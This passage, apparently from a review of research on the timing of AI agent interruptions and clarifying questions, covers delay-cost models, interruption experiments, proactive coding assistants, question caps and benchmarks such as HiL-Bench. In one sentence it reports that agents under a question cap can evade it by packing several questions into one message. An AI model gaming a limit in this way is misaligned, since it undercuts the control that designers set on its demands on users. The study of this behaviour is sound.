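The paper's general analysis does include immediate delivery as one of three candidate policies. So does Microsoft's *Principals and methods for balancing the timeliness of communications and information delivery*, a patent on the method. A designer should therefore calculate W(0), the cost of delivering at once, every time and compare it with any finite limit and with waiting until the person is free. (Both documents also print the condition for a minimum as W″(t) < 0, but a minimum requires W″(t) > 0.)

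Some messages are not worth delivering at all, because the person already has the information. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested this idea with 41 passengers in a simulated self-driving car. One version of the car's voice assistant spoke at every event. The other spoke immediately, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone.

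Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less interrupting, and trusted the two versions about equally. The researchers had chosen the response to each situation in advance, partly by judging whether the information would still be useful later. The experiment supports deciding case by case, but it did not test whether software can make those judgements.

### When the message is a question that blocks an agent

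The cost of delaying an ordinary message stops rising when the message is delivered, but if an agent can't continue without an answer to a query, the cost keeps rising until the person replies. Suppose the delay costs 5 cents a second because the agent is holding up an urgent release. Waiting until the office worker is free costs $2.16 on average, while interrupting her costs $1 if she answers immediately.

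If there is a 50% chance that she will answer immediately, and she otherwise replies once she is free, the expected cost of interrupting is $1 + 0.5 × $2.16 = $2.08, barely less than the $2.16 cost of waiting. If the chance of an immediate answer is below about 46%, the system should not interrupt.

People may also take longer to check on an agent unprompted than to check their email. Many check their inbox out of habit, but they may not think to look at an agent's window while they believe the agent is still working. An alert about a blocked agent can therefore be worth more than one about an email with the same rate of loss.

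The delay may cost nothing at first if the agent has other work to do. Suppose it has two minutes of work that does not depend on the answer. Interrupting the office worker immediately costs $1, and waiting until she is free costs about 13 cents. Finishing the two minutes of work and then interrupting her if she is still busy costs about 6 cents on average, assuming she answers at once. The agent should therefore post the question quietly as soon as it arises, so that she can answer if she becomes free, and send an alert only when it runs out of other work.

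Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which an agent can also search its records for the answer. In one of their examples, each period of delay, each notification and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available in half of the periods, and a single search has an even chance of finding the answer.

An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent does its other work. If not, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Asking immediately raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, so giving an agent more useful work can increase the demand on the person.

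The gain from being able to withdraw a question can be small. If the agent with other work could not search after asking, it too should search first, at an expected cost of 3.60. The option to withdraw lowers this by just over 1%, to 3.55, but the person answers 50% more questions. If the designer has set the cost of an answer even slightly too low, asking early could do more harm than good. The balance also changes when several agents are waiting for the same person, because each answer delays the others.

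Some delay costs increase in steps. A coding agent's model provider temporarily stores a processed copy of the session, and reusing that copy costs about a tenth as much as processing the session again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Some stored copies had expired after a pause of about five minutes, and almost all had expired after an hour.

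They estimate that keeping the stored copy through a developer's pause would save at most 19 cents on average each time it made a difference. That saving does not justify interrupting the developer before the copy expires, at a cost of $1. But a session with 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, would cost about $5 more to process again at the prices they list for Anthropic's Opus models. An agent with a very long session might therefore have a reason to ask just before its stored copy expires.

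### When busy spells last hours

The Microsoft logs covered people active at their desks, but someone who gives an agent a long task may leave for a meeting or go home. In the TraceLab logs, the gap before a developer's next message had a median of 1.4 minutes and an average of 46.7 minutes. Ten percent of gaps lasted longer than 20.6 minutes, and one percent lasted longer than 13.9 hours.

A constant rate λ can't produce this pattern. With an average of 46.7 minutes, it would give a median of about 32 minutes, and only one gap in a hundred would exceed about 3.6 hours. The logs include pauses after an agent had finished its work, so they don't directly measure how long developers take to answer a question, and they come from the researchers' own day-to-day use of coding agents. Even so, a system should probably expect a longer remaining wait the longer it has already waited. Of the gaps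 longer than 20.6 minutes, one in ten lasted more than 13.9 hours.

This changes the best policy even without a deadline. Suppose nine in ten questions reach the office worker during a short busy spell that lasts another minute on average, and one in ten during a long one that lasts another two hours on average. An interruption costs $3 and each minute of delay costs 10 cents. The overall average wait is 12.9 minutes. With a constant rate based on that average, the system would wait without a limit, at an expected cost of $1.29.

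A limit of about six minutes reduces the expected cost to 44 cents. By then, nearly all the short spells have ended, and a person who is still busy has about a 98% chance of being in a long one. Interrupting her is expensive, but cheaper than waiting another two hours. Achlioptas and Horvitz pointed to this problem in 2005, while working on policies that would update the odds as a busy spell continued.

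During long busy spells, the time until the person next checks her messages unprompted matters again. Suppose the office worker will be busy for another two hours, and the Helsinki email loses $0.059 a minute. Holding it until she is free costs $7.08, which is more than the $3 cost of interrupting her. But if she will check her inbox in 30 minutes anyway, leaving the email there costs only $1.77, so the system should not interrupt.

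A question sometimes costs least just before a long busy period begins. If her calendar shows a two-hour meeting at two o'clock and she is doing light work at five to two, a question costs $0.50 then. Ten minutes later, the assistant would have to interrupt the meeting or wait nearly two hours. To ask in time, the assistant has to look through the task for missing information before she leaves, instead of asking each question only when it reaches the step that needs the answer.

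## Testing timing rules on people at work

Much of the case for delaying messages rests on logs and calculations. Trials on people can show whether better timing helps them finish more work, make fewer mistakes or feel less annoyed. Researchers have often found one of these benefits without the others.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways for a system to interrupt someone. Immediate interruptions come at once, and scheduled interruptions come at fixed times. In negotiated interruption, the system signals that it has something and the person decides when to look. In mediated interruption, software chooses the moment. The 36 participants, most of them engineering students, played a video game in which stretcher-bearers catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each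 round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching puzzles arrived at unpredictable moments. An open puzzle covered the game, which kept running underneath.

In the immediate version, each puzzle opened as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player pressed a key when ready. The mediated version counted the diplomats on the screen and held puzzles back while there were many, but never kept more than about six waiting. The scheduled version released the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds.

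| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Answering puzzles correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Leaving few puzzles unanswered | Immediate and mediated | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Switching tasks rarely | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

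McFarlane's tests compared the order of each player's scores, so they show which method did better but not by how much. One player, whose scores the paper prints as an example, saved 80 of 118 diplomats with no puzzles to answer, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with the immediate method, 46 with the mediated method, and 39 with the scheduled method.

Systems that estimate a person's interruptibility use the mediated method. In this experiment, this method led to fewer wrong answers than interrupting players immediately, but players did not save significantly more diplomats. The software's estimate was crude because it counted diplomats without considering whether any were about to hit the ground. McFarlane noticed that some players could keep track of the hidden game in their heads and fit single puzzles into the gaps. Better software might also find these gaps, but it doesn't need to under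 the negotiated method, because players choose when to be interrupted.

A drawback of the negotiated method is that people put things off. For the Helsinki call, a quiet icon would be enough in the morning, but by half past one the assistant could no longer rely on the office worker to notice it.

Players also disagreed about the methods. Of the 35 who gave a valid ranking, 17 put the negotiated method first and five put it last. Players tended to do best in the game with the method they liked best, which is a good reason to let people choose a method in the settings. Their beliefs beforehand about how well they handled interruptions predicted nothing. The results probably overstate the benefit of the negotiated method somewhat for work like writing a report, which doesn't change while its author looks away, as the game did.

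### Waiting for a breakpoint

The simplest timing rule is to wait until someone finishes a task, which requires detecting when the task ends but not estimating attention. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people tasks that took about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers in their heads or answering questions about a passage. For half of the people, a news story or a question about buying shares covered the screen midway through a task. The other half saw the same items between tasks.

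| | Interrupted midway | Interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 25 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

People interrupted midway also took 3% to 27% longer on an interrupted task than on a similar uninterrupted one, depending on the kind of task. In the other group, the extra items caused no detectable slowdown. But when Bailey and Konstan compared the two groups directly, they found no difference in time spent on the main tasks, perhaps because people's speeds vary so much.

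More surprisingly, people in the midway group made as many mistakes on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. McFarlane saw something similar in six players who began with an uninterrupted game. They planned their moves at leisure until the puzzles started, then began moving the stretcher-bearers early in case another appeared. If expectation has this effect, an assistant with bad timing can harm an office worker's performance even when it isn't interrupting.

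In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey used longer tasks and chose the moments to interrupt more carefully. They showed 25 people recordings of someone editing a document, summarising a video or searching the Web, and asked them to mark where each step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps, at the points most viewers marked, such as after copying a reference and before saving it, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step. Sixteen other people then did the tasks and were interrupted at a predicted best moment, at a predicted worst moment, at random, or not at all.

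Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. People also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moment. But a designer needs to compare the best moment with a random one, because software without a timing rule doesn't always interrupt at the worst one. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best, but with only 16 people this difference was not statistically significant. Time pressure was the only measure that differed significantly between random moments and the best.

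Timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag. But the software recorded times in whole seconds, and the lags in other experiments differ by fractions of a second.

### Which breakpoints cost least

Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, asked whether some breakpoints are better than others. They interrupted 12 people 360 times between steps of video editing, route planning and document editing. Three features of a breakpoint best predicted the resumption lag: people resumed faster at a boundary between large parts of the task, when they had little to remember across it, and when the next step was easy. Together these features explained 26% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag.

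The researchers then built a model that used the features to sort breakpoints into low, medium and high cost, and tested it on 12 new people doing different tasks. The model picked the right class 53% of the time. The researchers compare this with 33% for random guessing, but always guessing "low" would have been right 47% of the time. The typical lag still rose with the predicted class, from 0.46 seconds for low to 1.01 for medium and 1.70 for high.

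If the office worker's time is worth $1 a minute, the difference in resumption lag between the lowest-cost and highest-cost classes is worth about two cents. She said she would pay $2.50 more to avoid an interruption while concentrating than during light work. Either she overstates the harm, or most of it comes from something resumption lag doesn't measure, such as errors, lost ideas or irritation. Iqbal and Bailey also mapped each task's structure by hand, and they say the model suits work with a mostly fixed sequence of steps, which rules out most writing.

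In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), researchers in Aachen and Munich tried to derive the workload at each breakpoint from theory before measuring anything. They had 48 students sort digits in six steps and included 42 of them in the analysis. Each step applied one of three rules, such as whether a digit was odd or even, in a fixed order that fell into two groups of three. An interruption of two or four seconds came before the second, third or fourth step.

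The researchers predicted that interruptions at these breakpoints would do the least harm before the fourth step, because that gap separates the two groups. They expected the most harm before the third step when that step returned to the rule used in the first, as in odd-even, high-low, odd-even. People seem to suppress a rule when they switch to another, so returning to it should take extra effort.

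| Interruption came before | Extra time to resume |
|---|---|
| Second step | 0.49 s |
| Third step | 0.64 s |
| Fourth step | 0.52 s |

Interruptions between the groups were less disruptive than those before the third step, but no less disruptive than those after the first. Returning to an earlier rule made no difference to how disruptive an interruption was. The memory-for-goals model did not fit the results any better, because it implies that interruptions should become more disruptive with every step completed. Interruptions raised the rate of steps done out of order from 1.5% to 7.3%, but their timing had no significant effect on these errors.

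The experiments agree most about how people feel. Both studies that asked people found them less annoyed by an interruption between steps than by one in the middle of a step. The time saved ranged from nothing measurable to about four seconds on a task. The evidence on errors conflicts. One experiment found a twofold difference and another found no effect of timing, although the second compared only gaps between steps. In all of these breakpoint experiments, the researchers knew where the steps ended because they had designed the task or were watching the screen. An assistant would have to work that out from the office worker's typing, and a pause might mean either that she has finished a paragraph or that she is stuck partway through it.

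### A week without email alerts

A more drastic rule is to send no alerts at all. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, logged 20 Microsoft employees for a week with email alerts on and a week with them off. Their earlier logging study had no such comparison.

On average, people used email about as much without alerts as with them. They spent 30.5% of their computer time in the email program with alerts and 31.7% without, and they opened it 21.9 times an hour with alerts and 19.3 times without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Four people never responded to an alert within a minute, and the other 16 switched to email because of an alert only 26% of the time. Visits prompted by an alert lasted 75 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for other visits.

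The averages combine two opposite responses. Without alerts, twelve people opened their email 41% less often on average, while the other eight opened it 131% more often. An alert shows the sender and the subject, which is often enough to decide that a message can wait. Without it, people have to open the inbox to find out, and those who fear missing something urgent will do so more often. Once there, they seem to stay and catch up. Among these eight people, visits of under ten seconds did not increase, but longer ones rose by 146%.

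The alerts had apparently tempted the others. One employee got more done without them but forgot to check for messages, which piled up. Iqbal and Horvitz asked 18 people whether they wanted their alerts back, and 17 did, including one who admitted to being more productive without them.

Some of this split is probably chance, because how often a person checks email varies from week to week and the researchers grouped people by whether their rate had risen or fallen. The week without alerts also always came second. People's own reports give the split some support. Seven said they had switched to email more often and six said less often, but the researchers did not investigate why.

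Turning off notifications may therefore replace interruptions from outside with ones people cause themselves. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. For people like the eight who checked more, a short list of senders and subjects at the edge of the screen might help more than turning off all notifications.

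The results also affect the alerting formula. The alert in the earlier example was worth $1.77 on the assumption that the office worker would otherwise look after 30 minutes. These employees opened their email program about once every three minutes of computer use, though a few people whose jobs required quick replies raised that average, and some visits were to the calendar. If the office worker looked every three minutes, the alert would be worth only about 18 cents. Turning alerts off can also change how often someone looks, so a measurement taken under one alerting policy may not hold under another.

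The field experiment with batched phone notifications found less stress with three deliveries a day, and it avoided order effects by assigning people at random. Predictable deliveries may be more reassuring than no notifications because people know the longest a message can be held. Participants' reports of feeling more productive don't show that they got more done.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

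Changing the timing of interruptions is one of several measures that can protect a person's work. *Effects of interventions to reduce the negative consequences of interruptions* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined 33 laboratory experiments that tested 49 measures of seven types. It cites work on training, on-screen reminders, vibrating signals and notification management.

They divided each difference by the spread of people's scores to put different experiments on one scale. On this scale, the measures raised accuracy on the main task by 1.03 and shortened the resumption lag by 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the measures was more accurate than about 85% of people without them, and resumed faster than about 70% of them. Accuracy on the interrupting task did not change significantly.

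These effects are large, but they average very different measures. Guo and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the type of measure and on whether the main task involved following a procedure, making a decision or solving a problem, so 1.03 is not a general estimate of the gain from waiting for a breakpoint. All the experiments took place in laboratories, where interruptions are frequent and people have little to do except cope with them.

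### Programming assistants that speak first

Software that offers help unasked is now tested mainly in programming, partly because code editors record much of what a developer does. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. One version answered only when asked. Another also started conversations and edited code by itself, at what looked like boundaries between tasks. The third did all of this, and also showed its own cursor moving through the file and could attach a conversation to particular lines of code.

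People understood the assistant's responses faster when it started the conversation at a boundary than when they had to ask. But the proactive version without a visible cursor disrupted their work, and they lost track of what it was doing. Adding the cursor and attached conversations significantly reduced both problems. Since both proactive versions used the same timing rules, this suggests that some interruptions seem badly timed because they are surprising. Some participants also felt that they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it, problems that measuring speed or acceptance would not reveal.

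How often the assistant speaks matters too. In Chen and colleagues' *Need Help?* (2025), a study with 65 participants, people preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reports the preference as 90% for that assistant and 47% for a more persistent version. These figures don't show which version helped people write better programs.

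*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in which fifteen professional developers used a proactive assistant in their ordinary work for five days. The assistant, a feature in an editor made by the software company JetBrains, suggested improvements to code quality at three moments: when the developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, when the developer rejected one of the AI's edits, and after a commit, which records a finished set of changes in the project's history. The researchers added the commit trigger after trying a prototype on seven developers, one of whom said that review should wait until the code feels ready.

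The assistant made 229 offers, or about three per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit and dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, for example after a rejected edit. They took 45 seconds to interpret what the assistant offered, compared with 101 seconds for answers they had asked for.

These differences may not be due to timing alone, because the offers also varied. After a commit the assistant offered to review finished code, and after a rejected edit it offered to explain the edit or suggest an alternative. The offer popped up in a corner after a commit but appeared inside the code at other times. The researchers did not randomly assign the same suggestion to different moments. The 45 and 101 seconds can't be compared directly either, because developers may ask for help mainly when a problem is hard. A commit is still a sensible default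 time to interrupt, because it fits the laboratory results on breakpoints and software can detect it without guessing.

A rejected edit, like other signs of trouble, can also mean either that the user wants help or that they want to be left alone. Al Awad and colleagues' filter treats frequent errors and corrections as reasons to withhold suggestions. PRISM's designers, by contrast, argue that a false alarm matters less when a user is visibly stuck. The dismissals after rejected edits slightly favour holding back, at least when the help would come from the same AI that just made a mistake.

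### Running a better trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant should hold questions until the office worker reaches a breakpoint. It could compare four policies:

- the assistant asks no optional questions and acts on its best guess
- it asks at once
- it waits for a random time, about as long as it would take to reach a breakpoint
- it waits for a breakpoint

Comparing questions asked at breakpoints with questions asked after random delays separates the effect of the moment from the effect of waiting, since some questions are resolved before the assistant asks them. Testing a policy of never asking shows whether the questions are worth the interruption. That policy will produce more wrong bookings, and the company has to weigh these errors against any improvement in the office worker's own work. Under every policy, the assistant should still ask for approval when a wrong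 action could do serious harm.

The company should use one policy for a whole week instead of choosing one at random for each question. If people make mistakes because they expect to be interrupted, those mistakes will affect every task that week, and a comparison of single questions would miss them. Different people should also try the policies in different orders. McFarlane found that players who started with a version of the game that gave them control, either the one without puzzles or the negotiated one, also saved more diplomats in all the later versions.

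A trial should measure both output and stress, because measuring output alone would have missed the extra stress in the 2008 email experiment. Someone who doesn't know which policy was in force should judge the quality of the finished work. Asking one short question about stress at the end of the day is better than asking after every interruption, because each prompt would be another interruption. At the end of the trial, people should rank the policies they tried, because in McFarlane's experiment rankings matched performance much better than ratings of a single method did.

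Most of these studies were small. A trial comparing two separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Having everyone try every policy usually reduces the number needed, but a trial with 15 or 20 people can still easily miss a useful effect. Recording hundreds of interruptions from each person doesn't solve this, because reactions from the same person resemble each other.

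Five days is also too short to tell whether people like an assistant or are just curious about it. A month under each policy would let the company compare the first week with the fourth, and extend the trial if people's responses were still changing. Before the trial starts, the company should decide how many extra wrong bookings it would accept for a given reduction in stress, because the policy with the fewest wrong bookings may not be the least stressful.

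## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

If the office worker has already said that "four" means her local time, the assistant shouldn't ask her again, however convenient the moment. Timing rules reduce the harm a question does, but they don't determine whether it should be asked at all. An agent also needs a way to check each question it drafts and drop those that would waste her attention.

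### Four checks on a draft question

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, score a question highly only if it passes four checks: the answer is missing from the conversation, no tool can retrieve it, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Each question below fails one check.

| Check | Question that fails it | What the assistant should do instead |
|---|---|---|
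| Is the answer missing? | "Four in London or four in Helsinki?", when she said so this morning | Use her earlier answer |
| Is it beyond the reach of any tool? | "What is your colleague's email address?" | Look in the address book |
| Does the task need it? | "Which colour should the calendar entry be?" | Use the default |
| Can this person supply it? | "Is your colleague free at four?" | Check the colleague's calendar or ask the colleague |

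A question can pass all four checks and still take more of her time and attention than the answer is worth, so the agent also needs to estimate the interruption cost.

### What a question costs the person

Most tests of agents that ask questions simply count the questions. Zhang and colleagues instead charge one unit for each message that asks the user something, and add up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking:

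cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is its value under the four checks, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both scores based on the conversation up to and including the question, but not the reply. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. An equally readable question about something the user had already explained might have a value of 1 and so cost 2.1 units.

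To test this measure, two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair. In half of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. For those pairs, excluding ties, the annotators chose the conversation with the higher cost 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted 74% of their choices, which suggests that unnecessary questions made the conversations tiring. Readability alone and the number of words in the questions each predicted about 57%, which was not clearly better than chance.

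However, the study was unlikely to detect an effect of wording. The conversations in each pair were similar in length and typically differed by 0.10 units in reading cost, compared with 0.70 in value. The annotators were also reading about someone else's interruptions instead of dealing with their own.

### Telling or training an agent to hold back

The simplest policy is to tell the agent to ask sparingly and briefly. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight models in four customer-service settings: a shop's order desk, an airline, a telecoms company, and WebShop, where the agent buys a product for a shopper. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who began with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked. With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per conversation. The instruction reduced attention cost by 16% but also lowered task reward, the benchmarks'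 score for completing the task, from 49.4 to 47.0 out of 100.

An instruction leaves the model to decide what "sparingly" means. Giving it an exact price for each question doesn't solve this unless the model has learned to use the price. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between guessing what the user meant, answering for several possible meanings, and asking. Its reward was:

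reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the answer

Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, and is equally likely to mean the men's or the women's team. On a scale of 0 to 100, a guess has an expected accuracy of 50, while asking which team the user means or answering for both could reach 100. Suppose also that the agent loses 20 points for asking a question and 1 point for each extra word in its answer. If answering for both teams takes 15 extra words, it scores 85, compared with 80 for asking and 50 for guessing. If the user is driving and has to listen to the answer, the agent might lose 3 points for each extra word instead. Answering for both teams then scores 55, so the agent should ask.

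Berant and colleagues found that prompted models failed to adapt to the stated costs, even when instructed to reason about which action would earn the most. The trained model did adapt, including to costs it had not seen in training. It learned from its best conversations with a simulated user. Because a good score on one conversation might only reflect a lucky guess, the researchers looked for the sequence of actions that earned the most on average across all the meanings a request could have. They leave the choice of α to others. A designer could set it from an estimate of how interruptible the user is at that moment.

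Another way to train a model is to use disagreement between language models as a sign that a request is unclear. *CLAIM* (2026) generates its training data by comparing the answers of several different models, so it does not need specialised data for each field. Disagreement is an imperfect sign, because models may also disagree when a clear question is hard, or agree on the same wrong assumption. The method also covers only a single round of clarification.

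### Capping the number of questions

An interruption budget limits an agent's questions even when the model tries to ask too many. In the customer-service tests, the prompt stated how many optional questions the agent could ask. Separate software blocked any beyond that number and told the agent to continue without an answer. Exchanges that company policy required, such as checking a customer's identity, did not count toward the limit.

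The table gives averages for the eight models. The last column is the increase in average reward from the row above, divided by the increase in average attention cost.

| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward | Share of full reward kept | Share of asking's benefit kept | Reward gained per extra unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% | – |
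| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% | 5.8 |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% | 3.3 |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% | 1.7 |
| No cap | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 |

Keeping 86% to 94% of the reward is a bigger sacrifice than it sounds, because agents earned 72% of it without asking anything. Questions added 14 points, and agents limited to one question kept only about half of that gain.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the user's attention is worth. Zhang and colleagues calculate a break-even value by dividing the reward lost under a cap by the attention cost saved. A cap of three loses 2.8 points and saves about 1.6 units, so it breaks even at about 1.8 points per unit. Anyone who values a unit above that is better off with the cap. Someone who values a unit at 4 points should allow one question, because the first earns 5.8 points per unit and the second only 3.3.

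These savings leave out required requests, which were a large part of what customers had to answer. Agents without a cap made 3.4 required requests per conversation, more than they made optional ones. When Zhang and colleagues also counted one unit for each required request, the savings from caps of one, two and three fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

An agent could also evade a cap by packing several questions into one message. With a cap of one, 64% of messages contained more than one question, compared with 53% without a cap. The total number of separate questions still fell by 68%, so packing explains little of the reduction.

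Packing several questions into one message helps explain why WebShop was different. A shopper can give a size, a colour and a price limit in one reply, and a single message on WebShop kept 93% of the benefit of asking, compared with 20% to 35% in the other settings. A cap of three also raised the attention cost on WebShop by 10%. The cap could only prevent questions, so the increase must have come from telling agents how many they could ask.

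The best cap also depends on the model. In the telecoms setting, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a penalty of 3 points per unit, the three models that used questions most efficiently did best with a cap of two or three, and the other five did best with a cap of one. Letting a model that asks poor questions ask more of them will mostly add to the user's work.

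The savings were smaller outside customer service. In a research task where the user had clues to the answer, caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by 16% and the reward by 3.1 points.

### Reviewing questions against memory

A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues added a review, in which the same model examines each draft question in a separate call. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already in memory or a tool can find it. The memory holds every user reply word for word, a summary of the task that the model can revise, and links from each summary entry to its evidence.

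With the same cap, this review reduced attention cost by a further 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions valued at 4 or less, but only 5% of those valued at 8 or more. At equal attention cost, reward was about the same with or without the review. The review also added an average of 1.8 model calls and eight seconds to each conversation.

Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates and lowered reward. This review had no access to earlier replies that had dropped out of the recent conversation, so in the telecoms setting GPT-6-Astra often asked customers again for a phone number they had already given.

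The gain in question value is less certain because it depends on which model scored the questions. On a sample of 1,989 questions, the gain was 3.5 points out of 100 using the main judge model's scores, but only 0.7 using Grok-4.6's, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The main judge's scores agreed with human annotators more often, though the researchers had developed the scoring instructions using that model.

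On WebShop, the model misapplied the review's check on tools. A product page lists the waist sizes in stock, and the model treated that list as an answer to which size the shopper wanted. About 95% of the drafts it blocked concerned requirements the shopper hadn't yet disclosed. The researchers then required it to justify each block by citing an earlier reply, naming a tool that returned the answer itself, or explaining why no answer would change its actions. In tests on three models, this raised reward from 40.0 to 45.2. But in development tests on the order desk, the same rule appeared to lower reward, so a designer can't assume that a review rule will work equally well elsewhere.

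### Why two tests of the value of information disagree

*Value of Information* reports good results with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they asked a question only if the expected value of the answer exceeded the cost of asking. The models had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which flight a traveller would prefer, and buy products on WebShop from vague requests. A correct diagnosis was assigned ten times the value of a correct animal guess.

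Two examples show why the stakes matter when an agent decides whether to ask another question. In a medical diagnosis task, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence settled on a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. In an animal guessing game, it asked 17 questions before settling on an alpaca, which it had already guessed correctly after eight. The value-of-information agent asked the patient more questions and stopped the animal game sooner.

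The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of model, task and cost. With GPT-4.1 on the flight task, it scored 0.35 after an average of 1.5 questions, compared with 0.32 for always asking three. On WebShop, it performed about as well as the alternatives.

The rule did badly when the penalty for asking a question was high. In the guessing tasks with Gemini, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that never asked scored 0. A correct calculation should, on average, do at least as well as never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

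Zhang and colleagues adapted the rule as a gate for customer-service questions and found that it saved no attention. In a follow-up on three GPT models, they gave the gate the same cap as the simple budget. The gate's questions scored 8.8 points lower for value than the budget's, and it earned 4.6 points less reward at equal attention cost. But the two implementations measure different things.

| | *Value of Information* | Zhang and colleagues' gate |
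|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an answer | Expected gain in the value of the outcome | Expected gain in the probability of the likeliest interpretation |
| Possible intentions | Set in advance by the task, such as a list of diseases | Up to five, which the model proposes |
| Price of a question | In the same units as the outcome | A fixed threshold of 0.27 on the probability gain |
| Rejected questions | Not asked | Sometimes sent anyway in the main test, after two failed revisions |

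The gate therefore does not account for the stakes. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of the time for the Helsinki call. If a right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, an answer would raise the expected outcome from 8 to 10, so it is worth 2. If a wrong booking would lose a client and is worth −80, an answer would raise the expected outcome from 1 to 10, so it is worth 9. In both cases an answer raises the assistant's certainty by 0.1, and the gate would block the question.

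The gate's estimated values were also uncorrelated with the judge's scores among the questions it approved. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't evaluate the original method in its original setting. The results do show that counting gains in certainty is a poor substitute for estimating the value of the outcome. The original rule remains untested in customer service, where nobody can list every possible intention in advance.

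Tools may make the rule easier to apply, because a tool specifies the values it needs. A booking tool, for example, might need a time, a length and a list of guests. Manan Suri and colleagues have used uncertainty to guide the questions that tool-calling agents ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the question to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its later use of tools. If the assistant is unsure about both the time and the length of the call, it should ask about the time, since the two colleagues can easily end a call early but a wrong time could make one of them miss it.

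### The questions an agent never drafts

Every filter described so far can only remove or improve a question the agent has already drafted. On WebShop, shoppers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no cap obtained only 31% of them, or about two. Missed questions were therefore a bigger problem there than unnecessary ones. A score for question value doesn't measure missed questions, so an agent that asks one excellent question and misses five others still scores well.

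Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents notice what they don't know. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, which gives the missing fact if the question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

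The main score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves) with precision (the share of its questions that target a gap). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
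|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

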